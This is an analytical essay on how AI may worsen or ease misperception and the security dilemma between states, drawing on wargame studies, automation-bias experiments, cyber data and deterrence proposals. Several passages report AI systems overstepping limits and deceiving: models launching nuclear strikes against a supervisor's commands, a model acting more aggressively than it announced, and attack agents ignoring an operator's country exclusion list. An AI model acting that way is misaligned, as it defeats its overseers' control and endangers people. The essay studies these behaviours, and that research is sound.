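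Practical difficulties have also kept deception from dominating warfare. British planners in the Second World War convinced the Germans, without any AI, that the Allies would land at the Pas-de-Calais rather than in Normandy. Yet commanders have often hesitated to try such schemes, because decoys use up effort that could go into fighting, and a deception that the enemy sees through is worse than none. AI makes it easier to fake an image, but the fake still has to agree with everything else the enemy knows. To hide its plans for Ukraine, Russia would have had to distort what its adversaries were learning from satellites, intercepts and human sources all at once.

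Deception can do further damage by creating suspicion. In the earlier set of 100 disputes, a system that is 90% accurate correctly labels 54 of the 60 weak opponents and cuts the risk of war from 40% to 4%. Suppose half of those 54 learn what the system looks for and trick it into labelling them "resolute". If A never finds out, it concedes more than it needed to, but the risk of war stays at 4%. If A knows how common the trick is, it can calculate that 33 of the 69 opponents labelled "resolute", or 48%, are really weak. That is above the 43% at which A gambles, so A makes the low offer to everyone and the risk of war returns to 40%. The opponents A ends up fighting are the resolute ones, which did not try to trick the system.

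Geist and Blumenthal expect reassurance to become harder in a similar way. Even if two states sincerely tried to be open with each other, neither could rule out that the other was showing it an elaborate fake. States might also lose the ability to judge the offence-defence balance, because they could not tell what their adversaries were hiding.

### Automated acts as signals

A signal of resolve, such as mobilising troops, works only if the rival believes that the government chose to send it. When software fires a shot or sends a drone across a border, the act reflects how somebody configured the software, perhaps months earlier, much more than what the leaders want now. To the rival, it looks the same as an act the leaders ordered. People tend to assume that someone intended what happened, as Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* points out, so the rival may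 well mistake a malfunction for a deliberate act.

Erskine and Miller write that fighting might start without a leader's order, for example if autonomous underwater or aerial vehicles reacted to each other in unexpected ways or if a system responded automatically to a cyberattack. When software only advises, a leader still makes the decision, but the rival cannot see how much the advice shaped it.

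Machines may also misread signals. Hughes reports on a RAND Corporation wargame in which the human players on both sides regarded certain moves as calming, while the AI systems treated them as threats. The systems tended to treat a withdrawal of forces as an advantage to pursue. When a player moved forces forward to show determination, they tended to treat the move as an imminent attack and opened fire. Each player therefore had to guess what the opponent was thinking and how both sides' machines would interpret a move.

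Hughes attributed this to machines that look for statistical patterns and have no concept of another mind. That explanation is weaker now, since newer language models reason at length about what an opponent believes, but they can still misread an opponent badly. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports 21 games, totalling 329 turns, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. On every turn, both sides simultaneously announced an intention and chose an action, and the action did not have to match the announcement. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. At middle levels, 70% of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. Its opponents could see this record but did not adapt to it. At one point GPT-5.2 concluded that Claude was poor at judging or controlling its own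 behaviour, and overlooked the possibility that Claude was exceeding its announcements deliberately.

Payne also built accidents into the game. The program had a 5 to 15% chance of replacing each nuclear-level action with a more violent one, and only the side responsible knew when this happened. At least one accident occurred in 86% of the games. After one of its own, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might now think it willing to escalate unpredictably, and that it could take advantage of this. In two games, accidents escalated GPT-5.2's already extreme choices to all-out nuclear war. The games show that a player may exploit an accident rather than explain it, but they cannot show how often real governments would mistake accidents for deliberate acts, because the rules made the two indistinguishable to the opponent.

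Explaining that an AI-directed system made a fatal error, such as shooting down an aircraft by accident, might not help. Research described in Just Security suggests that national security experts are less forgiving of such an error than of the same error by a person. They may want to punish the rival for handing the decision to a machine.

This problem is not new, since governments have always had to guess whether a pilot or a local commander was acting on orders. Automation can even make some signals clearer. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz in which automated nuclear systems may have made threats more credible, because leaders had less control over whether to carry them out. This helps deterrence but makes any malfunction far more dangerous. Governments can also say which decisions they reserve for people, though rivals have no easy way to check such promises. *The Nuclear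 Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will control the use of nuclear weapons. Proposed hotlines between the United States and China would also give leaders a way to explain an accident.

### Over-trust and under-trust

Erskine and Miller call deference to computers automation bias. Its opposite is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports an experiment on how 9,000 adults in nine countries responded to such advice. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and used the wings and tail to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. They did five practice rounds and then ten real ones, with 7 or 10 seconds for each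 picture and parts of the aircraft obscured. After most answers they received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then revise their choice. The researchers varied at random whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still being tested.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Army academy at West Point, and compared them with 702 young civilians from the original sample who had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 cases (3.9%), and the civilians in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). When the researchers counted only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age,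 sex and practice scores, they estimated rates of 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the civilians. The cadets were also almost twice as likely to change their answer on advice from a well-tested source as from one still being tested, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

The cadets' greater resistance to wrong advice is the strongest reply to the worry about over-trust, since it suggests that military training, or at least the kind of person who receives it, offers some protection. Kahn and colleagues also found that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice, with rates of algorithm aversion around 45%. That figure is probably too high. The 702 civilians each played five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 45% of them, or roughly 1,580 rounds, which is almost exactly the number in the analysis. The analysis therefore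 seems to include people whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to change it. This flaw does not explain why the cadets resisted wrong advice better. They were more accurate in practice (77% against 52%), so wrong advice should have contradicted them more often, giving them more chances to be misled.

Too little trust in an automated system can be deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

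The experiment is weaker evidence about analysts who study a rival's intentions, because a cadet who doubts the advice can look at the aircraft's tail again, but an official who reads that a foreign leader is bluffing has no picture to check. The cadets were also students answering a survey for a tiny amount of course credit. The risk may grow as systems improve, because a review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Training individuals would not be enough if an army's standing procedures called for too much trust in a system.

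### What language models recommend in simulated crises

The harm from trusting AI too much depends on how bad its advice is, so several teams have put language models in the position of national leaders or asked them what a leader should do.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran the first large study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each simulation, eight copies of one model ran eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base, running each ten times in each of three scenarios. All five models tended to build up their armed forces, even in a scenario that began with no attack. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in at most about 0.2% of their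 actions. GPT-4-Base did so in about 7%, but it lacked the training that teaches commercial models to follow instructions and avoid harm. The researchers called the work a proof of concept and warned that the wording of their prompts probably affected the results.

*Nuclear Deployed*, a later study by Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), ran 14,400 simulations with 12 models. These included Claude 3.5, GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*. Some of the models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. Xu and colleagues designed the scenarios to expose conflicts between a model's goals of being helpful, harmless and honest, so the results show that such behaviour can happen but don't measure how often it would happen in ordinary use. The simulations put one agent under pressure rather than setting two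 states against each other, so their main lesson for international politics is that a government may be unsure what its own system will do.

Payne's games had the most alarming results. In 95% of them, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

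The rules strongly influenced this result. The side that acted more aggressively gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won. One of the two leaders was profiled as highly tolerant of risk, and some scenarios warned that an opportunity might not come again. A player trying to win under these conditions has good reasons to escalate. Payne did not test human players, so the results don't show whether people would have behaved differently.

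Jensen and colleagues got very different results in August 2026. They wrote 151 scenarios and asked eight models to choose a course of action from a fixed list. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3. In crises, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, though they recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22%. These rates are per answer, so they can't be compared directly with the earlier study's rates, which are per game of many turns. But GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies, and a model's behaviour evidently depends a great deal on the setting.

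A model's advice also depends on chance. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24% of them, the same model sometimes recommended a nuclear option and sometimes a non-nuclear one. The models recommended nuclear threats or use about three times as often for North Korea as for the United States (31% against 10%), which may partly reflect real differences in doctrine. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese rather than English. So two officials in the same ministry could ask the same question and receive opposite advice, and a rival with a copy of the same model could not work out which advice the ministry had followed.

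OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced all of their models in these studies with newer ones. The exact rates are therefore a poor guide to current systems, especially since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 behaved so differently from each other in 2024. Inconsistency looks more persistent, because researchers found it in both the 2024 and the 2026 models.

None of these results estimates the risk of war between governments that keep people in charge. Simulations in which models act directly can show which way their advice leans and how stable it is, but they leave out the people who would weigh, challenge or ignore that advice. Lamparth and colleagues came closer to a real decision in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), which gave human experts and language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario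 strongly affected the models' responses. But the study compared models with people, and governments are more likely to use the two together. A better test would give some officials a model's advice during a simulated crisis, give others none, and compare their decisions.

### Speed

Misreading a rival does less harm if there is time to correct the mistake. Officials can look for a second source, wait to see what the rival does next, or telephone. AI shortens the time between seeing something and acting on it, and militaries often buy it for that reason. With the Maven Smart System, a targeting system that grew out of Project Maven, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. Kahn and colleagues write that in the 2026 war against Iran, the system reportedly brought senior commanders information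 in minutes that had once taken hours or days. American plans for faster command also partly cover nuclear forces, according to Help Net Security.

Hughes worries most about combining fast software with fast weapons. A hypersonic missile leaves very little time between detection and impact, and people under time pressure fall back on mental shortcuts. An officer may still have to approve each shot, but the approval becomes a formality. Hughes cites the American Patriot missile batteries that fired on friendly aircraft in 2003 as a sign of what can happen when decision times are short.

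Payne's games also show how a player behaves when waiting means certain defeat. GPT-5.2 won none of its four games without a deadline and six of its eight games with one, mainly because it became far more willing to escalate as the end approached. In two of those games, Gemini noticed GPT-5.2's habit of making threats and not carrying them out, predicted more restraint, and lost to a nuclear attack. The deadline limited the number of turns, not the time for thinking about each one, so this behavior is closer to Fearon's account of preventive war than to haste. Payne also notes that the games with deadlines used different scenarios, so he could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

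Faster analysis can also give leaders more time. If a report takes ten minutes to prepare instead of three hours and the deadline for a decision stays the same, leaders gain almost three hours for debate. They lose that time only if someone brings the decision forward because missiles are on their way or the rival is expected to move first. Decisions to start a war are seldom that rushed. Washington's allies had months to consider its warnings about Ukraine, and they doubted them for reasons other than lack of time. The danger of a rushed decision is greatest once fighting has begun or when leaders fear a disarming first strike.

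### How AI could reduce misperception

Governments could also use AI to catch their own mistakes. According to Stanford HAI, a university institute, the usual arguments for using language models in a crisis are that they can process more information than people and can help officials communicate with each other. A system could flag what is unusual about a military exercise, as American analysts did themselves in September 2021. Officials could also use it to test the assumptions behind an assessment, such as the French and German belief that Putin had weighed the consequences of an invasion as they had.

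There are some hints that models could help adversaries avoid escalation and find ways to cooperate. In one of Payne's games, Claude observed that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for a planned first strike, and it de-escalated. In another, two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon. When Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of questions and let the models reject the listed options, they did so in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, each time proposing to cooperate on certain conditions. An adviser that suggests overlooked options could be useful to officials. The 1903 railway memorandum, for example, left out the possibility that neither side would build.

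But in a different game, Claude escalated sharply even after describing an "extremely dangerous escalatory spiral", on the grounds that backing down would look weak. No experiment described here tests whether governments misread their rivals less often when they use a machine critic.

The design of a system probably matters more than the choice of model. Kahn and colleagues cite research that the best protection against automation bias is a system that makes users check its output. Inconsistency in a model's answers could even be useful. On Jensen and colleagues' figures, an official who asked a model the same question five times would find disagreement on more than half of crisis questions, instead of seeing a single confident recommendation. A system that showed officials these disagreements would slow decisions, so a government would buy one only if it wanted to decide more slowly.

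### Where each mechanism adds uncertainty

Deception mostly makes a state less certain about where a rival's forces are and what they can do, because forces leave physical traces that the rival can hide or fake. It can also obscure intentions, though less directly, for instance when a government stages preparations for a war it doesn't plan to fight. Automated acts, by contrast, mainly create uncertainty about interests and resolve, because everyone may be able to see what a drone did without knowing whether a government meant it. Automation also adds some doubt about capabilities, since even the owner may not know how the software will behave under fire.

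Over-trust in AI makes officials surer of an estimate than the evidence allows, whether it concerns a rival's positions, capabilities or intentions. They are least likely to notice this with intentions, which are the hardest to check. Fast decisions also leave less time to correct errors of every kind. A second satellite pass may correct a mistake about positions within hours, but finding out what a rival wants usually takes longer, because it means making an offer and waiting for the answer.

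## Whether AI worsens the security dilemma

A government could read its rival's intentions correctly today and still fear what the rival's AI will be able to do in five years. This fear is at the centre of the claim that AI worsens the security dilemma. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Outsiders cannot easily observe how capable a state's AI is.
2. The same model can serve attack, defence and commerce, so building one reveals little about its owner's aims.
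3. AI helps attackers more than defenders.
4. A state that gets ahead in AI may stay ahead.
5. Therefore even a state that wants only to be safe must race.

The conclusion depends on only some of the four premises. The fourth is essential, because a state that can catch up easily can wait and see what its rival does. There must also be some doubt about whether the rival will hold back, and either of the first two premises is enough to create it. The third affects how much a lagging state has to fear. A state with strong defences could tolerate being second, unless its rival's lead grew large enough to overwhelm them. The argument also assumes, without saying so, that racing makes a state safer than holding back does.

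### What outsiders can see

Satellite images let states count one another's missile silos but not judge how well an AI model reasons. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects separate papers on the competition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most valuable tasks at least as well as people. Kreps argues that because AI progress happens inside datasets, private code and computing clusters, states struggle to check one another's capabilities and tend to assume the worst.

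Even a familiar technology can be used in surprising ways. Meserole points out that in the 1930s the major powers knew roughly what aircraft and mechanised artillery could do, but nobody was sure how an army would use them until Germany overran Poland and France.

AI is in one respect easier to follow than most military technology, because companies sell it. Meserole calls markets an important source of information about capability, and warns that separating the American and Chinese industries would remove it. But markets don't reveal everything. In 2026 Anthropic gave only selected companies and researchers access to the version of Claude behind Project Glasswing, a programme for finding software flaws. The largest AI projects need enormous data centres, which are easier to see, so outsiders can judge the scale of a rival's effort better than its results.

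A rival that could see more would not always be reassured. In Fearon's model of preventive war, a state attacks because it correctly expects the other to grow stronger. Poor visibility makes a race more likely to start by mistake, but a race can also start between governments that see each other clearly. The first premise therefore worsens the problem but is not essential to it.

The second premise is better supported, at least for general-purpose models. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) gives several examples of how little separates civilian from military uses. Computers that model the climate can also run simulations for military planners. A customer-support model can be adapted to analyse intelligence, and a commercial logistics tool can plan military supplies. The difference becomes clearer when an army connects the model to its own equipment and tests it there, which takes time and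 leaves traces. A finished weapon may therefore reveal much more about a state's intentions than possession of a capable model, which reveals almost nothing.

### Attack, defence and the scale of investment

AI does not inherently favour attack or defence. Software that recognises patterns can detect an intruder on a network or help an intruder avoid detection. In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) accept this but argue that tools for attack are often easier to build, because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything.

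Whether AI worsens the security dilemma may depend on how much both sides spend. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that the offence-defence balance can change as both sides invest more. Earlier writers usually described it as a fixed ratio, for example that an attacker must spend three dollars for every dollar of defence. In 1940 Germany got around the Maginot Line, the French border fortifications, because France had not extended them along the Belgian frontier, partly to save money. If both countries had had twice the resources, France might have closed the gap, and Germany's extra tanks would not have made up for it.

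They develop the idea with a simple model of an invasion. In the version they plot, an attacker can strike at any of ten points along a front. At most one unit of troops can usefully fight at each point, and the attacker needs twice the defender's strength there to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker concentrates its own.

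As both sides add units equally, attack first becomes easier and then impossible. If each side has one unit, 0.8 units break through. If each has two, the defender has only 0.2 units at every point, so the attacker can put a full unit at each of two points, lose 0.4 at each, and get 1.2 units through. If each has four, 0.8 units get through, and if each has five, none do.

The reversal happens because the front has a limited number of points and a defender who fully covers a point holds it. Some kinds of attack don't meet these conditions. A warship that fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, with an 80% chance of stopping it, lets through on average 2 missiles out of 10 but 20 out of 100. Firing more interceptors would not create a complete barrier, because they would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect growing missile arsenals to keep favouring the attacker.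 They think defence against drone swarms might eventually catch up, since defending drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, but they consider this far from certain.

AI lets both sides scale up quickly, because copying a program costs little, while raising another army division takes years. Even if AI changes nothing else about a conflict, it may move both sides to a different part of the curve.

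### Cyber operations as the hard case

Attackers and defenders in cyberspace both look for flaws in software, attackers to break in and defenders to report them so that the developer can fix them. A zero-day is a flaw that an attacker knows about and the developer doesn't. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a system has *N* flaws, the attacker finds *a* of them at random and the defender finds *d*. The attacker can then expect to hold *a*(*N* − *d*)/*N* zero-days.

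In the model, a flaw stops being useful to attackers as soon as a defender finds it. In practice, somebody has to write a fix and everyone who uses the software has to install it. The third column of the table below shows the results if defenders fix only a quarter of the flaws they find. There are ten flaws, and both sides find the same number.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable by the attacker if defenders fix all they find | Usable by the attacker if defenders fix a quarter |
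|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| **3** | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| **5** | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| **7** | 2.1 | 5.8 |
| **9** | 0.9 | 7.0 |
| **10** | 0 | 7.5 |

In the middle column, better tools help attackers until each side finds half of the flaws, and after that they help defenders. In the right-hand column, they help attackers throughout. Better tools eventually help defenders only if defenders fix more than half of the flaws they find. The effect of AI on cyber conflict may therefore depend more on how fast people repair software than on who has the better tool for finding flaws.

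The evidence from 2026 is consistent with this. Defenders are finding flaws at a rate that would have been impossible a few years ago. Times Leader's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* reports that Project Glasswing found more than 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. A tool Microsoft tested on the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, took about 22 minutes and $3.60 to verify each suspected flaw. Google's threat analysts found that flaw disclosures roughly doubled over the first half of the year, but that hackers had exploited only about 0.2% of them.

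That last percentage can fall even while the number of attacks rises. AI Central's *Examine Your Assumptions* (2026), also citing Google, reports that attackers exploited an average of eight zero-days a month in 2025 and eleven a month in 2026, with 22 in August alone. Companies have also not fixed flaws as fast as they are discovered. Times Leader cites a study in which companies fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting last year. Unlike the quarter in the table, this figure covers only flaws already under attack, which companies have the most reason to fix.

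One campaign shows how attackers benefit from the delay. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes how a single operator set a few hundred AI agents to work on a print-management program on the last day of August. The agents ran on a cheap open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. They wrote attacks for two flaws that had been public for four days and broke into their first victim in under four hours. The campaign eventually reached 395 organisations in 48 countries, half of them schools. The agents also ignored the operator's list of 28 countries to avoid. If a government's agents did the same, they could attack a state the government had meant to leave alone.

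Garfinkel and Dafoe identified a reason AI could help defenders sooner than the basic model implies. If both sides use similar tools, they may find the same flaws, so a defender who looks first removes the flaws the attacker would have found. In August 2026 the security firm Calif used an OpenAI model to find two serious flaws in PHP, a language that runs about 70% of websites. Days later another firm, Wiz, independently found the same flaws with a Google model. This is only one case of overlap, and both firms were defenders. The discoveries also didn't prevent attacks from being attempted. News of the flaws leaked in October, and attack attempts reached Amazon's decoy servers 12 hours before the fix came out.

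The balance between attack and defence also varies by target. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) contrasts the Chrome browser, which updates itself often, with power grids and water systems, whose operators may leave flaws open for years because they cannot interrupt service or because their software's maker has gone out of business. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that cyberspace favours attack and nine that it favours defence. For example, an attacker needs only one success, but usually has to get past several layers of defence to achieve it. Lohn finds that AI would strengthen some of these arguments, weaken others and leave the rest unchanged, and concludes that no single answer covers the whole field.

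For now, defenders seem to be ahead of attackers at finding flaws but slow to fix them, which leaves poorly maintained systems more exposed than before. It is less clear how much this adds to the security dilemma. Lohn notes that cyberattacks played a fairly limited part in Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and hackers can't occupy territory. A state that fears an attack on its power grid has a reason to build cyber weapons, but it doesn't face the danger of conquest that worried European leaders in 1914.

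It is also debatable whether a greater advantage for attack makes the dilemma worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* analyses a model in which two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. States do best when defence has a large advantage, because a small army can then deter an attack. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because deterrence requires heavy spending and the wars that still occur are large. When attack has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and less costly. If this is right, a moderate shift towards attack could do more harm than an extreme one.

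### How long a lead lasts

The fourth premise has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, the first state to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks, gains a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, identify two conditions for this. The jump in capability would have to be sudden, because rivals could match or interrupt a gradual improvement. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because a state does not have a decisive advantage over a rival that can still destroy its cities.

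Fearon doubts that the second condition can hold. In the 2025 collection, he argues that AGI would not enable a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power or provide a perfect defence against its weapons. Both tasks are enormously complex, and no state could test its plan under real conditions. The defender could also use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a warhead. A much richer and better-armed state still could not invade a nuclear rival safely.

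This is a strong argument against the decisive version of the premise, but it doesn't reassure states without nuclear weapons and may not reassure nuclear states either. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, stresses that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly expects to lose its deterrent may attack as readily as one that correctly expects to.

In the weak version, a lead in AI makes a state steadily richer, and military strength follows. The Industrial Revolution gives this some support. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, notes that income per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany between 1830 and 1890 but rose by only 7% in Russia. China's share of world manufacturing fell from about a third in 1790 to 6% in 1900, while Europe's rose from about a quarter to 62%. No single invention caused these changes, and every state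 could see them coming. Katzke and Futerman are too quick to assume that gradual progress allows rivals to keep up, since many states failed to do so in the nineteenth century. But a lead of this kind takes decades to build, so it gives a state good reason to adopt AI widely and much less reason to rush an untested system into service.

Theft could also shorten a lead. Anyone who copies a model's trained parameters gets the model without paying to train it, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that any project could keep out a determined foreign intelligence service.

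### Whether there is an AI arms race

Scharre denied in 2021 that there was an AI arms race, though politicians and journalists often speak of one as fact. He used political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which requires the military spending of two or more states to grow abnormally fast at the same time. The growth must come from their rivalry and not from domestic causes, their foreign policies must be closely linked, and their capabilities must be roughly comparable. Wallace put normal growth in military budgets at 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10%, sometimes as much as 25%.

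The United States and China arguably met the arms race criteria of rivalry and comparable strength, but Scharre found that spending on AI was far too small to qualify. One estimate put US military spending on AI research at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of a budget of more than $700 billion. Private companies spent much more, but mostly not on weapons. Scharre also objected to the word "arms", because AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile.

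A test based on the whole military budget could easily miss a race in one technology. If American military spending on AI had doubled every year from its 2020 level while the rest of the budget stayed the same, the total budget would not have grown by more than 10% in a year until the fifth year. Spending on AI is also hard to count, as Scharre acknowledged, because it is spread across many programmes. A figure from 2020 is also a poor guide to spending in 2026.

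American policy has since moved closer to the language of a race. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Katzke and Futerman observed the following month that the idea had little influence so far, and that most American policymakers wanted a general lead in technology rather than a rush to build one system. In July 2025 the White House called its AI plan *Winning the Race*. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that investment in training AI doubled every year for nearly a decade. That is faster than any military budget grows in Wallace's scheme, but most of the money came from companies seeking profit.

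A race is under way, but it is mostly among companies, and nobody has shown that it meets Wallace's definition of an arms race. Scharre thought "security dilemma" was the better description, and this still seems right. States can make each other less safe without unusual military spending, for example by deploying systems before testing them properly. Scharre cited the V-22 aircraft, whose developers were under pressure to meet a deadline and carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. That effect later contributed to a crash that killed 19 people.

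AI companies face the same temptation. In the 2025 collection, Brundage points out that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each let the company relax its safeguards if competitors relaxed theirs. Companies had sometimes held models back for many months before release, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers a few days to a few weeks.

### Superintelligence as a trust dilemma

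Katzke and Futerman challenge the unstated premise that racing makes a state safer. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. They argue that these assumptions make a race extremely dangerous, for three reasons.

If a state tries to build an AI system that can defeat any army, a rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a strong motive to attack the project before it succeeds. The state could avoid an attack only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, it could keep the project secret, or the rivals were confident of winning the race themselves. If the project survives, its builders may lose control of the system after a rush that left little time for safety. If they keep control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's democratic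 institutions.

A state that understands these dangers would rather that nobody built superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face what they call a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as the stag hunt. They use the following illustrative payoffs:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A: 10, B: 10 | A: 0, B: 2 |
| **A races** | A: 2, B: 0 | A: 1, B: 1 |

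(The published table matches its description in the text only if the column player's payoff is listed first.) A state in this position races only if it expects its rival to race.

Katzke and Futerman infer that even verification that is far from perfect could make cooperation possible. This is true with their numbers. If *p* is the chance that B holds back, restraint is worth 10*p* to A and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. But the result depends on the assumption that being left behind is only slightly worse than racing together. If being left behind is worth −100 instead of 0, A needs to be about 93% sure that B will hold back. If racing together is also worth −100, A loses nothing by holding back and should do so however little it trusts B.

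The disagreement is therefore about how much safer it is to race and tie than to stay out and lose. People who think any race is likely to end in war or loss of control will see little difference, while those who think AI is controllable and that a rival would use it to dominate will see a huge one.

Another example in the same paper shows how demanding the condition can be. The United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it regards as equally disastrous. It therefore builds, even though it knows it may destroy humanity. To make restraint attractive, verification would have to cut the chance of a Chinese project to below 10%. But if the risks of war and of a coup at home raised the total danger of racing to 30%, the United States would do better to hold back even without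 verification.

Hendrycks and colleagues are sceptical of voluntary restraint because armed forces want some of the most hazardous capabilities, such as hacking, and without verification each side would keep developing them in secret for fear that the other was doing the same. They also expect officials to accept a high risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind, as some people in the Cold War said they would rather be dead than red.

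The model also assumes that governments only want to be safe. A government that prefers winning alone to mutual restraint is in a prisoner's dilemma, and rivals may suspect a government of this preference even when it doesn't hold it. Katzke and Futerman quote an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which urges democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Readers in Beijing would have little reason to take this as a promise of restraint. Finally, states have to be able to tell a superintelligence project from ordinary commercial work. Katzke and Futerman think states can do this as long as such projects need the very largest data centres.

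### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states rely on threats where they lack trust. They argue that a state cannot safely ignore a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, because the rival could lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. On this view, other states will disable the project before it is finished, and a state that expects this has little reason to begin. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the leading powers.

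They set out a ladder of increasingly serious measures:

1. Spies gather information from a developer's messages, devices and buildings.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly spoil the training of the model or make its chips fail.
3. Open cyberattacks disable data centres or their power supply.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy them.
5. The attacker strikes many data centres or threatens targets unrelated to AI.

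The lower rungs are meant to make the higher ones unnecessary. Governments would explain the ladder to each other in advance, so that nobody mistook a limited attack for the start of a wider war. They would build large data centres far from cities and allow some inspection, so that rivals could spare those that only serve consumers. They would also agree not to protect their projects too well. The 1972 treaty on anti-missile systems similarly kept both superpowers vulnerable so that neither would be tempted to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues think that building data centres underground would be impractical anyway, because it could take three to five times as long and push the cost of a project into the hundreds of billions of dollars.

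One important weakness in the analogy with nuclear deterrence is that nuclear threats mostly deter a state from using a weapon, whereas sabotage has to stop a state from developing a capability. Nobody can miss a nuclear attack, but a state considering sabotage must decide in advance which projects are dangerous and when they are close to success. If it can judge the size of a project but not its results, it may attack a harmless one or wait too long. States may also disagree about where ordinary progress ends and a bid for dominance begins.

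A further difficulty is that secret sabotage can be hard to recognize. Training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider an advantage because it gives a saboteur cover. But a government that cannot distinguish sabotage from a software fault doesn't know whether its rival is carrying out the threat, and may blame the rival for an accident. Mueller similarly argues that threatening to retaliate is a poor way to protect AI projects from attacks that nobody can trace.

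The scheme also depends on the third premise. If AI lets defenders find and fix nearly all the flaws in their own systems, as Garfinkel and Dafoe think possible in the long run, hackers will no longer be able to disable a well-protected project. Spies and insiders might still succeed, but otherwise the next option would be a missile strike. Better computer security, though good for almost everyone else, would therefore make the scheme more dangerous.

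A physical attack on another great power's data centres would be an act of war. Katzke and Futerman agree with Hendrycks and colleagues that a state might order one, but they treat this as a reason not to start a race, because the victim might retaliate and the exchange might become nuclear. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence, the attacker would have risked nuclear war to prevent a loss of deterrence that would not have happened.

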